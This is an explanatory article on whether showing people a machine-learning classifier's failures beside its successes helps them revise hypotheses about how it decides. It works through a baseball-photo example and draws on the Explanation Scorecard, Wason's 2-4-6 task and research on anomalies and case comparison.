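# Failure and success examples as a way to revise hypotheses about how a machine-learning model decides

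## What is a failure–success pair, and what is it meant to do?

A failure–success pair puts an input that a machine-learning model got wrong (a failure case) beside one that it got right (a success exemplar), so that a person can compare them. A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour comes from patterns in example data rather than from rules that a programmer wrote. People who work with such a model rarely know what it responds to, and they often guess wrong. The pair is one remedy proposed in explainable AI, the field that tries to make these models understandable to people. Its proponents hope that the comparison will lead users to reconsider what they believe about the model, or to think of a possibility they had not considered.

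### A classifier for baseball photographs

In *Won't you see my neighbor?*, Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues (2022) worked with a classifier, a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. It sorted photographs into "baseball" and "not baseball". Of the 9,023 images, 4,750 had to do with baseball, and most of the others showed sports such as soccer, basketball and lacrosse. A neural network already trained on a large general collection of images turned each photograph into an embedding, which here was a list of 4,096 numbers. Inputs that the system treats as similar have embeddings that lie close together. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, then used the embedding to label the photograph. The label was right more than 90% of the time.

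The rest were misclassifications, or wrong labels. A soccer photograph labeled "baseball" is a false positive, and a baseball photograph labeled "not baseball" is a false negative. Many classifiers also give each label a probability or score, called its confidence. One photograph might be labeled "baseball" with a confidence of 0.95 and another with only 0.55. These numbers may not match the actual share of correct labels, and how closely they do is called calibration.

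Glasgow and colleagues asked people to predict the classifier's labels. One of the better predictors said they had expected bats and gloves to matter, but came to think that "the field and players uniform seemed to be more critical". Each of those views is a hypothesis about the model, meaning a testable statement of what the model responds to or where it fails. A mental model is a person's whole working picture of how a system behaves, and it consists of hypotheses like these. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) write in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* that a good mental model lets a person understand the system's behaviour, and a very good one lets them predict it.

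The participant's remark does not establish that the classifier relied on fields and uniforms, but the inference is plausible. *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (2022) describes an image model that did worse on baseball gloves in pictures without people, and also in pictures with people but no baseball field. The missing field did not fully explain the worse performance, because the model was also less confident on some similar images that showed a field.

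Suppose the participant was right, and another user still thinks the classifier relies on bats and gloves. A correctly labelled photograph of a batter in a full stadium gives this user no reason to doubt that. Then the user sees two photographs side by side. The classifier labelled a glove on a kitchen table "not baseball" and the same sort of glove on a uniformed fielder's hand "baseball". If gloves determined the label, the classifier would have labelled both photographs "baseball", so the surroundings are an obvious explanation to consider next.

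*Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Veinott and colleagues, 2021) compares this kind of contrast to a scientific experiment: if only one thing varies and the result changes, that thing caused the change. The two glove pictures fall short of this because they differ not only in the field and the uniform but also in the lighting, the size of the glove and the presence of a person. The pair is therefore better evidence against the glove hypothesis than for any particular replacement.

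### The Explanation Scorecard

Hoffman and colleagues (2023) claim in *Evaluating machine-generated explanations* that such comparisons help people revise their hypotheses. The paper sets out the Explanation Scorecard, a scale for rating the explanations AI systems give their users. Klein, Hoffman and Mueller (2021) presented the first version, which the 2023 paper dates to 2020, in *Scorecard for Self-Explaining Capabilities of AI Systems*. They wrote it for the explainable-AI programme of DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense.

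The scale ranks explanations by how far they support "sensemaking", the effort a person puts into working out how the system behaves. Below the first level is a null category, where the user gets nothing and can only guess. The seven levels are these:

1. **Surface features:** the parts of the input that the system drew on, for example a heat map over a photograph.
2. **Instances of success:** cases that the system got right.
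3. **Instances of failures:** cases that the system got wrong, often next to successes.
4. **AI reasoning:** the rules or logic by which the system decides.
5. **Diagnosis of failures:** the reasons why it got particular cases wrong.
6. **Exploration:** contrasts that show how the output would change, or stay the same, if some feature of the input changed.
7. **Interactive adaptation:** feedback from the user that improves the system or its explanations, while the user's own mental model improves too.

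The level numbers only indicate order, so a system at Level 6 is not twice as explanatory as one at Level 3. A higher level also doesn't have to include the lower ones, so a system can offer exploration without ever showing a failure.

### What Level 3 adds to its neighbours

According to Hoffman and colleagues, comparing failures with successes "allows the reconsideration of hypotheses and the generation of alternative hypotheses". These are separate benefits, and a user could easily get the first without the second. For example, someone who sees the glove on the kitchen table may give up their hypothesis about gloves without having an alternative.

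The argument for the first benefit is that users who see only the heat maps and successes of the lower levels may form several hypotheses about the rule the system follows, and failures can rule some of them out. Hoffman and colleagues add that explanations at Levels 1 and 2 may make people feel confident in a system that does not deserve it, and that failures serve as cautionary tales. They also suggest that failures may stand out more as systems improve.

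Level 3 is broader than the failure–success pair. It includes failures on their own, because under its definition they only "often" appear in contrast with successes. A case may also count as a failure if the system reports a low probability or low confidence that its output is correct. A photograph that the classifier correctly labelled "baseball" at 0.55 could therefore appear among its failures. A search based on low confidence alone would also miss a soccer match labelled "baseball" at 0.95. It is clearer to use "failure case" only for a wrong output and to treat low confidence as a warning, since the output may still be correct.

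In the baseball example, Level 2 gives the user a page of correctly labelled ball games. These show what the classifier can do, but nearly all of them will contain gloves, uniforms and a field together. Level 3 adds cases the classifier got wrong, which have some chance of contradicting a false hypothesis.

At Level 5 the system gives the reason for the error. It might tell the user that it missed the glove because no field was in view. The user can accept or doubt this hypothesis, whereas at Level 3 the user has to come up with one. Finding the right diagnosis can be hard even for specialists. *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* gives the example of a model that misses cups in photographs of sports stadiums. The model may miss them because it relies on context, such as a dining table. But the cups in those photographs are also small, and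 standard image processing may shrink them to a few pixels. To give a diagnosis, the system has to determine which explanation is right, whereas it can show the failures without doing so.

Level 6 lets the user examine inputs that are not in the collection. For example, the user could erase the field behind the fielder, run the classifier again and see whether the label changes. An altered input that shows what change would alter the output is called a counterfactual. A failure–success pair requires only two recorded cases and their labels, but the user has to accept any other differences between the two pictures.

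These comparisons have moved down the scale. Mueller and colleagues print an earlier version with eight rows, counting the null category as the first. In it, failures ranked above AI reasoning, and comparisons, including those of successes with failures, had their own level above failures. In the 2023 version, the comparison is part of Level 3, one step below AI reasoning. Hoffman and colleagues attribute their revisions to discussions with system developers and to scoring published systems; no experiment on users prompted them. Mueller and colleagues had warned that the order did not show which level would work best in a given case, though they supposed that higher levels generally offer more relevant information.

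### How the scale fared on published systems

To try out the Scorecard, Hoffman and colleagues searched for work on explainable AI and found 165 articles. They excluded reviews, opinion pieces and papers about formal properties of models, and kept those that showed machine-generated explanations. That left 33 articles describing 34 systems. They reported searching for articles from 2019 to 2021, but some of the scored papers are older.

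Two raters scored the systems independently and agreed on only about half of them, partly because it was not always clear what counted as a "success" or a "failure". For instance, if a film recommender only reports what share of viewers liked a film, it is hard to say that the system got anything right. Discussion raised agreement to 70%. A third rater then joined, and agreement between pairs of raters ranged from 70% to 87%. After further discussion, all three agreed on every score. Because the raters were revising the definitions as they went, this final agreement is weak evidence that a new group would score the systems the same way.

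| Level | Systems |
|---|---|
| 1. Surface features | 9 |
| 2. Instances of success | 3 |
| 3. Instances of failures | 2 |
| 4. AI reasoning | 6 |
| 5. Diagnosis of failures | 0 |
| 6. Exploration | 12 |
| 7. Interactive adaptation | 2 |

These counts come from the paper's list of scores for each system, which has 14 systems at the top two levels, although the paper's conclusion gives 11. The low count for Level 3 may leave out systems that also have Level 3 features, because each system received the highest level that any part of its explanation reached. For example, one tool for analysing self-driving vehicles shows users both successes and failures, but it counts only under Level 6 because it also lets them change the input. Winikoff, Thangarajah and Rodriguez (2025), in *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI*, criticise the Scorecard for giving each system a single number. Their alternative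 records the features of an explanation separately, including whether it indicates confidence.

Neither of the two systems at Level 3 is a clear example of a failure–success pair. One is the game-playing agent that Anderson and colleagues studied with 124 people. It is at Level 3 because, as Hoffman and colleagues read the study, the agent sometimes failed and viewers could watch its reward fall. The experiment varied whether people saw heat maps of the agent's input, bars showing its predicted score for each action, both, or neither. People who saw both described the agent significantly better than people who saw neither. But all four groups went through the same 14 decisions, so the result cannot show what watching the failures contributed.

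The other system is *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018), a method for mapping which pixels matter to an image classifier's output. It repeatedly covers random parts of a picture and records how the model's score changes. In one example, the model gave a photograph of two birds a probability of 100% for "bird" and 39% for "person", and RISE produced a separate map for each label. Hoffman and colleagues regard the high and low probabilities as a comparison of a success with a failure. However, both come from the same photograph, so the user has no second case to compare. Petsiuk and colleagues argued for keeping people out of the evaluation because a model may rely on cues that no human would think of, and they were not trying to measure what users learn.

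### A claim from theory

Only 11 of the 165 reports in the survey discussed experiments with people. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found 18,254 papers on explainable AI, a much larger set. They read the 253 whose titles or abstracts mentioned testing with people and found that 128, or 0.7% of the total, had carried out such a study. The true share is probably higher, because the search would have missed studies not mentioned in a title or abstract. Even if it had missed nine studies in ten, the share would be about 7%, close to the proportion that Hoffman and colleagues found in their smaller set.

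The Scorecard paper does not fill this gap for Level 3. Its claim that failures help people revise their hypotheses rests on cognitive theory. Hoffman and colleagues draw on research showing that people remember material better when they attend to its meaning than to its surface, and on studies in which learners understood more after explaining things to themselves. They also cite decades of work on tutoring software, from which they conclude that an effective tutor must let learners compare cases. These are reasonable grounds for expecting that comparing errors and successes will help. But unlike a student with a tutor, a person trying to find out what drives an image classifier may have nobody to turn to who knows the right answer.

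Hoffman and colleagues tested whether raters could apply the scale to published systems. They did not compare users who saw failures with users who did not. They leave open whether higher-level explanations help people form richer mental models, and they suggest that researchers vary the level of explanation in future experiments.

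## Why can correct predictions leave a wrong hypothesis standing?

One user thinks the baseball classifier relies on bats and gloves, and another thinks it relies on the field and the uniforms. Both expect it to label a photograph of an ordinary game "baseball". It does, so both predictions are correct, and neither user learns who is wrong about the reason for the label.

If a hypothesis implies a result that does not occur, then the hypothesis or another assumption behind the prediction is false. If the result does occur, the hypothesis may still be false, because a different hypothesis may imply the same result. The philosopher Karl Popper built his account of science on this asymmetry. He thought researchers should look for evidence against their hypotheses.

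A model's correct prediction can disconfirm a hypothesis about how the model decides. For example, the hypothesis might imply that a classifier will mislabel a photograph, but the classifier labels it correctly.

### The 2-4-6 task

Wason (1960), in *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, tested whether people look for disconfirming evidence without prompting. His rule was "three numbers in increasing order of magnitude", but he told 29 psychology students, one at a time, only that 2, 4, 6 fitted a simple rule. To discover the rule, they wrote down other sets of three numbers, with a reason for each, and he told them whether each set fitted. He asked them to announce the rule only when they felt highly confident. If they were wrong, he said so, and they could carry on for up to 45 minutes.

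Six students announced the correct rule on their first attempt. Thirteen announced one wrong rule, nine announced two or more, and one never announced any. The most common wrong rule on the first attempt was that the numbers increase by two. A student who believes this may try 8-10-12 and then 20-22-24. Wason will say "yes" to both, and to any other set that increases by two, because the correct rule requires only that the numbers increase. Such tests can never contradict the student's rule.

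Of the 22 students whose first announcement was wrong, 15 had not tried any set that conflicted with the reasons they had given. These 22 tried an average of 3.7 sets before announcing a rule, while the six who succeeded averaged 8. The successful students also tried more sets that conflicted with their own ideas than sets that fitted them. One of them started with even numbers increasing by two, then tried 2-6-10 and 2-6-8, and later 1-17-23.

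A "no" from Wason often didn't help students see that their guess was wrong. The set 6-4-2 got a "no", but a student who thought the rule was "increasing by two" would have expected that. Only a "yes" to a set that broke the student's rule, such as 1-17-23, could show that the student's rule was too narrow.

Even when told that their rule was wrong, students did not always abandon it. More than half of the sets they tried immediately after a wrong announcement still fitted the rule that Wason had just rejected. Three students announced the same rule again in different words. One of them, who gave up after 45 minutes, first said that the middle number was the mean of the outer two, and later that the third number was the second plus the difference between the first two.

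Wason acknowledged that some students may have assumed only one rule could fit 2-4-6, as in the number puzzles they knew from tests. This may explain why ten of the thirteen who announced a single wrong rule announced the correct rule next. Once they knew their rule was wrong, they tested more widely.

The task also differs from looking at failure cases because the students had to invent their own tests instead of being shown them. *Sensible reasoning in two tasks* (1989) gives some reason to think that it matters how much people have to come up with themselves. Students in that article consistently tried to disconfirm hypotheses when they only had to assess them, but used a different strategy in the 2-4-6 task, where they also had to produce the hypotheses.

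### When positive tests work

Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, dispute the usual conclusion from Wason's experiment, that people are biased towards confirming what they believe. They describe his students as using a positive test strategy, which means testing a hypothesis by trying cases that fit it. For the hypothesis "increasing by two", 6-8-10 is a positive test and 2-4-7 is a negative test. Which kind of test can expose a false hypothesis depends on how the hypothesis relates to the true rule.

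| True rule, compared with "increasing by two" | Example | Can a positive test expose the error? | Can a negative test expose it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broader | Any increasing numbers | No | Yes: 2-4-7 fits the true rule |
| Overlapping | Three even numbers | Yes: 1-3-5 does not fit | Yes: 4-6-2 fits |
| Narrower | Consecutive even numbers | Yes: 1-3-5 does not fit | No |
| No cases in common | None here, because 2-4-6 fits both | Yes, every time | Sometimes |
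| Identical | Increasing by two | There is no error | There is no error |

Wason deliberately gave his students a case from the top row. Outside the laboratory, people rarely know which row applies to them, but Klayman and Ha argue that positive tests are often the better choice. This holds when what is being predicted is rare and the hypothesis covers about as many cases as the true rule.

Suppose a classifier labels 200 of 10,000 photographs "baseball", and the user's hypothesis also picks out 200, but only 150 photographs are in both groups. Then 50 photographs fit the hypothesis but do not get the label, and another 50 get the label but do not fit the hypothesis. A positive test picks a random photograph from the 200 that fit the hypothesis, so it has a 25% chance of finding an exception. A negative test picks a random photograph from the other 9,800, so its chance is about 0.5%.

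In general, if *p* is the share of cases with the label, a positive test is (1 − *p*)/*p* times as likely as a negative test to find an exception. In the invented collection, this ratio is 49. About half of Glasgow and colleagues' photographs involved baseball, so the ratio there would be close to 1, and neither kind of test would be much more likely to find an exception.

This calculation assumes that the user draws at random from all the photographs that fit the hypothesis. Someone who thinks gloves matter could test this with a photograph of a glove in a shop window, but may well choose one of a glove on a fielder's hand, since most gloves in sports photographs are worn by fielders. Both are positive tests, but the fielder's photograph also shows a field and a uniform, which might explain a correct prediction even if the glove doesn't matter.

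Klayman and Ha describe a similar mistake in research on how people judge personality. Participants who wanted to find out whether someone was an extrovert often chose to ask, "What would you do if you wanted to liven things up at a party?" Introverts and extroverts give similar answers, so the questioner learns very little from the answer. In later studies, people chose reasonably informative questions when they had the opportunity.

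### Two hypotheses about the classifier

A case is discriminating when two rival hypotheses predict different model outputs for it. How much it helps the user choose between them depends on how probable the result is under each hypothesis. The probabilities in this table are invented, and the user starts with even odds between the two.

| Result | Probability under "bats and gloves" | Probability under "field and uniforms" | New odds, "field and uniforms" to "bats and gloves" |
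|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary game, correct label | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1 to 1 |
| Ordinary game, wrong label | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1 to 1 |
| Glove in a shop window, wrong label | 0.1 | 0.8 | 8 to 1 |
| Empty ballpark, correct label | 0.1 | 0.9 | 9 to 1 |

To update the odds, the user multiplies them by the ratio of the two probabilities. For an ordinary game the ratio is 0.95/0.95, or 1, so the odds are still even after a hundred correctly labelled games. The user now has good evidence that the classifier handles ordinary games, but no evidence about which hypothesis correctly describes how it does so.

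A failure on an ordinary game is just as useless for telling the hypotheses apart, because both allow for the same few errors. The missed glove (a failure) and the empty ballpark (a success) are both strong evidence because the hypotheses predict different results for them. If the two results are independent under each hypothesis, together they move the odds to 72 to 1.

The shop window would have been informative even if the classifier had labelled it correctly. A correct label has a probability of 0.9 under "bats and gloves" and 0.2 under "field and uniforms", so it would have moved the odds to 4.5 to 1 in favour of gloves. Klayman and Ha measure the value of a test by how far a person should expect the result to shift their belief, in either direction, before they see it. By this measure, an ordinary game has a value of 0. The glove in the shop window has a value of 0.35, so the user should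 expect their 50% belief in the glove hypothesis to move by 35 percentage points on average.

Odds of 72 to 1 favour "field and uniforms" over "bats and gloves", but both hypotheses could be wrong. A classifier that detects a large patch of mown grass would also miss the shop window and recognise the ballpark, and the user may not have considered that possibility.

Failures matter most to a user who starts by assuming that the classifier recognises baseball as a person would. Suppose this assumption gives a 0.95 chance of a correct label for both the shop window and the empty ballpark. The correct label for the ballpark was strong evidence against gloves, but it hardly separates this assumption from "field and uniforms", which gives it a probability of 0.9. The missed glove has a probability of only 0.05 under the assumption, so it favours "field and uniforms" by 16 to 1. The assumption predicts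 success on any picture that people find easy, so only a failure on such a picture can count heavily against it.

### From surprise to a new hypothesis

The calculation requires at least two hypotheses. A user who has only considered gloves may find the missed glove puzzling, but they have no other hypothesis under which to compare its probability.

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce used the word abduction for the kind of reasoning that produces hypotheses to explain an observation. Hoffman, Clancey and Mueller (2020), in *Explaining AI as an Exploratory Process*, assembled his scattered writings on it into a sequence of five steps. Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, applies the same sequence to people who are trying to work out why an AI system produced an output. With the missed glove it might go like this:

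1. The user observes something surprising: the classifier labelled an obvious baseball glove "not baseball".
2. They think of possible explanations. The glove may be too small, the shop's lighting may be odd, or the classifier may need to see a field.
3. They judge how plausible each explanation is, perhaps by checking whether the classifier recognised other small gloves.
4. They settle on the explanation that fits best, at least for now.
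5. They apply it to new photographs and revise it if those do not fit.

The process starts with surprise, which depends on what the user expected. Someone who had no view about the shop window, or who expects computers to make silly mistakes, has less reason to look for an explanation. Coming up with an explanation then depends on what the user knows. Peirce wrote that a hypothesis may come "like a flash", which a designer cannot easily bring about. Hoffman and colleagues note that there seems to be little research on how well people produce plausible hypotheses.

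The Data/Frame theory of sensemaking, which Klein and colleagues developed from studies of experts, describes a less orderly process. A frame is a person's initial account of how something works. People form a frame from data, but the frame also determines what they notice and treat as data. If the user's frame is that the classifier looks for objects, they may examine the size and angle of the missed glove and ignore the background. Miller explains that poor decisions often come from fixation, where people search for evidence for one hypothesis without considering others, while good decision makers look for evidence both for and against a hypothesis.

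There is some evidence that anomalies, observations that do not fit what a person believes, can lead people to look for other explanations. Trickett, Trafton and Schunn describe a laboratory study in which Alberdi, Sleeman and Korpi (2000) gave botanists a classification task that included "rogue" plants, which did not fit the apparent categories. The botanists paid attention to the rogues. One of their main strategies was to recall knowledge they had not yet considered, which led them to examine new features and form new hypotheses. However, they knew a great deal about botany, and most users have no comparable knowledge of image classifiers.

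### Do anomalies change people's minds?

People can also find ways to keep their hypothesis. Chinn and Brewer (1993), in *The Role of Anomalous Data in Knowledge Acquisition*, collected examples from the history of science, psychology and science teaching, and sorted them into seven responses. A user who believes in gloves could respond to the shop window in any of these ways:

- **Ignore it:** they scroll past.
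- **Reject it:** they decide that someone recorded the label wrongly.
- **Exclude it:** they say that shop displays are not what the classifier is for.
- **Hold it in abeyance:** they assume that an explanation in terms of gloves will turn up later.
- **Reinterpret it:** they say that reflections in the window hid the glove.
- **Make a peripheral change:** they now believe that the classifier looks for gloves, but only brown ones.
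- **Change the hypothesis:** they give up gloves.

Only the last response abandons the original idea. Chinn and Brewer later tested the list in *An Empirical-Test of a Taxonomy of Responses to Anomalous Data in Science* (1998). The results generally supported it but led them to add an eighth response.

The most similar example in their review comes from an experiment by Wisniewski and Medin (1991). Students guessed whether city or farm children had made a set of drawings, gave the rule they were using, and then learned whether they were right. They seldom gave up a rule after a wrong guess. One student attributed a drawing to a city child because it showed a television character, reasoning that city children watch more television. After learning that a farm child had drawn it, the student decided the character came from the child's imagination. A photograph of a glove is less open to interpretation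 than a child's drawing, but users still have to decide which of the photograph's many features matter.

Gershman (2019) argues that keeping a hypothesis despite contrary evidence can be rational for someone who has a strong prior belief and a plausible additional assumption that would explain the anomaly. For example, reflections really might have hidden the glove. A classifier that is right 90% of the time also makes some mistakes that have nothing to do with the user's hypothesis.

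But the possibility of chance errors also lets people explain away evidence against their hypothesis. In an experiment by Gorman (1986) that Chinn and Brewer describe, participants tried to discover a rule after learning that any result contradicting their hypothesis had a 20% chance of being wrong. They often dismissed such results, apparently assuming these were the faulty ones. A user who knows the classifier's error rate could similarly dismiss the missed glove.

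In *Psychological Responses to Anomalous Data* (1992), Chinn and Brewer tested how often 54 undergraduates discounted contrary evidence. All the students read about the theory that a meteor impact caused the mass extinction at the end of the Cretaceous. Some read five pages of varied evidence for it, and the others read about a single piece. Everyone then received two pieces of evidence against the theory and a rival theory that volcanoes caused the extinction.

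The students rejected the contrary evidence in more than half of their responses, whether they had read a lot of support for the meteor theory (57%) or a little (54%). They changed their theory in 23% of responses if they had read a lot of support and 39% if they had read a little. By the end, students who had read the five pages still preferred the meteor theory, rating their belief in it at 7.2 out of 10, compared with 4.3 for the volcano theory. The others preferred the volcano theory, by 6.1 to 4.5.

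People may reject a classifier's errors less often than those rates suggest. Some students read a scientist's conclusion about the whole earth based on a small laboratory model, and one objected that the earth was "much too big and different" for that. A classifier's user can check the photograph and run the classifier on it again, so the failure is hard to deny, although its meaning is still open to argument.

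In their review, Chinn and Brewer also report that people are more likely to change their minds if the evidence is credible and unambiguous, if there are several pieces of it, and if a plausible alternative is available. In a study by Mynatt, Doherty and Tweney (1977), most participants who got ambiguous evidence against their hypothesis kept it, whereas 91% of those who got unambiguous evidence moved to a correct or partly correct one. Klahr and Dunbar (1988) found that people were less likely to abandon a contradicted hypothesis if they had no alternative ready. Wason had pointed out that rejecting a rule doesn't logically require a replacement, but people seem reluctant to give up a bad hypothesis when they have no other.

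In *Explaining increases belief revision in the face of (many) anomalies*, Williams, Walker and Lombrozo (2012) directly tested whether belief revision depends on the number of anomalies and on whether people try to explain them. They asked 275 adults to work out how a university ranked students from different courses. The correct rule ranked students by how far their marks were from the class average, relative to how widely marks in that class usually varied. A student 4 points above average in a class where marks typically differ from the average by 3 points therefore ranks above a student 6 points above average in a class where they typically differ by 8. Most people find other rules more natural, such as ranking the higher mark first.

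Each participant studied five ranked pairs of students for 90 seconds each. One or four of these pairs, depending on the condition, contradicted the intuitive rules. In half of the conditions, participants were asked to explain why the higher-ranked student came first. In the other half, they studied as they liked and were asked to type their thoughts. Before and after studying, everyone ranked ten new pairs. For some of these, the correct rule gave the opposite ranking from all the intuitive rules.

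With four anomalies, people who explained the rankings improved more on those critical pairs than people who only typed their thoughts. With one anomaly, explainers improved slightly less, though the difference was not significant. Williams and colleagues suggest that people who try to explain a single anomaly may explain it away, but their data do not establish this. More anomalies did not significantly help people who studied freely, even when four of their five examples contradicted the intuitive rules.

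The number of anomalies and their share of the examples rose together in this experiment, so it is unclear which mattered. The participants were also learning a fixed ranking rule with no errors, which is easier than working out what drives an image classifier. With those reservations, the result favours showing users several failures that contradict the same hypothesis and asking them to explain each one. A tool that only displays the failures is closer to the free-study condition, where extra anomalies made no significant difference.

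## What does a success add when it is shown beside a failure?

A user who wonders why the classifier missed the glove in the shop window might suspect the glass, the price tag, the electric light, or the glove's small size and tilt. They are less likely to suspect that the classifier missed it because something, such as grass, was absent from the picture.

Suppose the user also sees a success example, a correctly labelled photograph of a similar glove at the same size and angle, lying on the grass of a ballpark. Size and tilt cannot by themselves explain why the labels differ, because both gloves are small and tilted. The user is also more likely to notice that the shop has no grass. The success therefore leaves fewer possible explanations and may add one that the user had overlooked.

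A feature that both photographs share may still be part of the explanation. For example, the classifier might miss small gloves only when there is no grass around them. The pair shows only that size is not the whole explanation.

### Near misses

The computer scientist Patrick Winston built a program around this kind of comparison and described it in his 1970 thesis, *Learning Structural Descriptions from Examples*. A teacher chose examples from which the program learned to recognise simple toy-block structures, such as an arch made of two upright blocks with a third lying across them. After a correct example, the teacher could show the same blocks with the uprights pushed together, labelled "not an arch". Only the gap had changed, so the program revised its description of an arch to require that the uprights not touch.

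Winston called such an example a near miss, because it falls outside the category for one identifiable reason. A random heap of blocks is not an arch either, but it differs in so many ways that the program could have learned little from it.

A failure–success pair works like a near miss if the two inputs differ in only one respect. However, Winston's teacher knew what makes an arch and could build an example that isolated one requirement. The classifier's user does not know which respect matters and usually has to choose from existing photographs.

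### Structural alignment

The psychologists Dedre Gentner and Arthur Markman have a theory, called structural alignment, of why similar cases are easier to learn from. In this theory, people compare two things by matching their parts and the relations between those parts. A user who compares the two gloves matches one with the other, then matches the surfaces under them. The shelf and the grass are what Gentner and Markman call an alignable difference, because they have the same role in the two scenes. The price tag has no counterpart at the ballpark, so it is a nonalignable difference, and people are less likely to notice it.

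The theory implies, surprisingly, that people should find it easier to name a difference between similar things, such as a hotel and a motel, than between dissimilar things, such as a magazine and a kitten. Gentner and Markman tested this in *Structural Alignment in Comparison* (1994). Participants had limited time to name one difference for as many word pairs as they could. They named more differences for the similar pairs, and the advantage was mainly in alignable differences.

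This is a reason to show the missed glove beside another glove rather than an aerial view of a stadium, which would give the user almost nothing to match. But alignment only affects what people notice, and the classifier may respond to something else. The price tag could have changed the label even if most users would overlook it.

### How many explanations does a pair leave open?

Suppose the two photographs differ in *k* features, and some combination of these accounts for the different labels. Each feature is either in the combination or not, so there are 2^*k* combinations. The empty combination cannot explain the difference, which leaves 2^*k* − 1 possible explanations.

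| Features that differ | Combinations that could explain the change |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 7 |
| 5 | 31 |
| 10 | 1,023 |

A user who sees only the failure and lists ten suspicious features has 1,023 combinations to consider. If a success shares seven of those features and differs from the failure only in the other three, 7 combinations remain.

Users can easily undercount the differences between two images. The shop window and the ballpark differ mainly in setting, but that includes five differences: the ballpark has grass instead of a shelf, daylight instead of electric light, and chalk lines, and it lacks the glass and the price tag. There are 31 possible combinations of one or more of these differences. A user who concludes that the classifier "needs a baseball setting" has grouped all five under one name.

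Even 31 is too low, because the formula leaves out alternatives. If the photographs differ in grass and daylight, it counts grass alone, daylight alone and the two together, but not the possibility that either one would have been enough. But the user doesn't have to treat every combination as equally plausible. For a classifier that learned from sports photographs, grass is a more plausible explanation than the absence of a price tag.

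### Testing whether the difference is the cause

The user might find a much closer pair, with the same glove in the same light, on a shelf in one photograph and on grass in the other. This would still show only that the label changed along with the grass. Any two photographs also differ in thousands of pixel values that nobody would think to list. The classifier's scores for the two may be almost the same, at 0.49 and 0.51, so that a trivial difference was enough to change the label. Someone who searches thousands of photographs for a pair that fits the grass hypothesis may well find one even if grass doesn't matter.

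To test whether the grass causes the label, the user has to change only the grass. To see whether grass is enough to get the label "baseball" in the shop photograph, they could cut out the glove, paste it onto a picture of grass and run the classifier again. If the label changes to "baseball", something in the edit caused it. They could then replace the grass in the ballpark photograph with carpet to test whether that photograph needs grass to get the label.

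The edits can introduce other differences, such as hard edges on a pasted glove or shadows that fall the wrong way, and the classifier may respond to those. The user can check this by pasting the same glove onto gravel. If the label changes there too, the grass was not the reason. They would then need to repeat the test with other gloves, because a result from one photograph may not hold for the rest.

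An edit also has to mean something to a person. Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images*, note that changes to a few pixels, too small for people to see, can sometimes change a classifier's label. Such a change produces a very close near miss, but it would not suggest any hypothesis that the user could put into words. In two studies, Delaney and colleagues asked people to explain wrong labels by changing images of handwritten digits and doodles. People made larger, meaningful changes that brought the image closer to a typical member of the class they had in mind, rather than looking for the smallest change that would work.

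### What students learn by comparing cases

Most of the evidence that comparison helps people learn comes from research on teaching. *A Time for Telling* (Schwartz and Bransford, 1998) describes an early experiment in which adults prepared to learn the names of letters in an unfamiliar alphabet. One group spent 12 minutes copying the letters, another spent 10 minutes contrasting each letter with every other, and a third did not prepare. The contrasting group then learned the names significantly faster, while the copying group did no better than the group that had not prepared.

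Schwartz and Bransford tested whether contrasts also help with ideas. In three classroom studies, college students analysed simplified designs and results from well-known psychology experiments. One set, for example, was about how people remember a visit to the doctor. The students then heard a lecture or read a text on the principles behind the results. About a week later, they predicted the results of a new, hypothetical experiment.

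Students who analysed the contrasting cases before the lecture or text made more accurate predictions than students who read about the distinctions between the cases and then heard the lecture. They also did better than students who summarised a relevant text before the lecture. *Learning Through Case Comparisons* (Alfieri, Nokes-Malach and Schunn, 2013) gives effect sizes of 1.71, 1.77 and 1.46 for the three experiments. An effect size of 1 means two groups' average scores differ by one standard deviation, and researchers usually call anything above 0.8 large.

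But students who analysed the cases twice and heard no lecture also predicted less accurately than those who analysed the cases and then got an explanation. Schwartz and Bransford argue that novices can notice distinctions without a theory that explains why they matter. A user who sees a failure–success pair without an explanation is in much the same position as the students who heard no lecture.

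*Do contrasting examples facilitate schema acquisition and analogical transfer?* (Gick and Paterson, 1992) is closer to Winston's idea. Gick and Paterson asked whether contrasting examples help people grasp the general pattern behind a set of problems and apply it to a new one. Schwartz and Bransford cite the paper to support the view that contrasts help people notice information they might otherwise miss.

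Alfieri and colleagues combined 57 experiments on case comparison, not including Gick and Paterson's. A positive effect size means that people who compared cases learned more than people who studied another way.

| Experiments or tests included | Effect size |
|---|---|
| All 57 experiments | 0.60 |
| Comparing cases, against studying a single case | 0.92 |
| Comparing cases, against studying the same cases one after another | 0.37 |
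| Learners looked for similarities | 0.68 |
| Learners looked for similarities and differences | 0.28 |
| Learners looked only for differences | −0.19 |
| Perceptual material, such as pictures | 0.72 |
| Test immediately after studying | 0.57 |
| Test on a later day | 0.22 |

The best estimate of what showing cases together adds is 0.37, because both groups studied the same cases. It is based on about 200 separate tests. The larger figure, 0.92, also includes the benefit of seeing a second case at all. The effect was less than half as large on later tests, so users may not remember what they learned from a few pairs.

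The results on similarities and differences seem to count against failure–success pairs, which are meant to make people look for differences. The negative figure is weak evidence because it comes from seven tests in one experiment on solving equations. The gap between 0.68 and 0.28 is based on far more data. However, Alfieri and colleagues put all three of Schwartz and Bransford's experiments in the "similarities" group, although Schwartz and Bransford describe their students as finding distinctions. These experiments have some of the largest effects in the analysis, so the gap would be narrower if they were in another group.

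A more serious problem is that most of the experiments used two cases that illustrated the same principle. For example, students might read two stories in which people solve a problem by sending small forces towards a target from several directions, then work out what the stories have in common. Alfieri and colleagues counted pairs with one unrelated story as an alternative to case comparison, and people learned much less from them (the effect size was 0.82 in favour of related cases). An unrelated story is not a near miss, and nor is a second story that illustrates the same principle, so these results are not evidence for or against near misses.

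Williams and colleagues found that people who tried to explain several anomalies improved more than people who only studied them. The closest equivalent in the baseball example would be two failures side by side. A user who sees a missed glove in a shop and a missed bat in a garage can look for what they share, then check whether a success lacks that feature.

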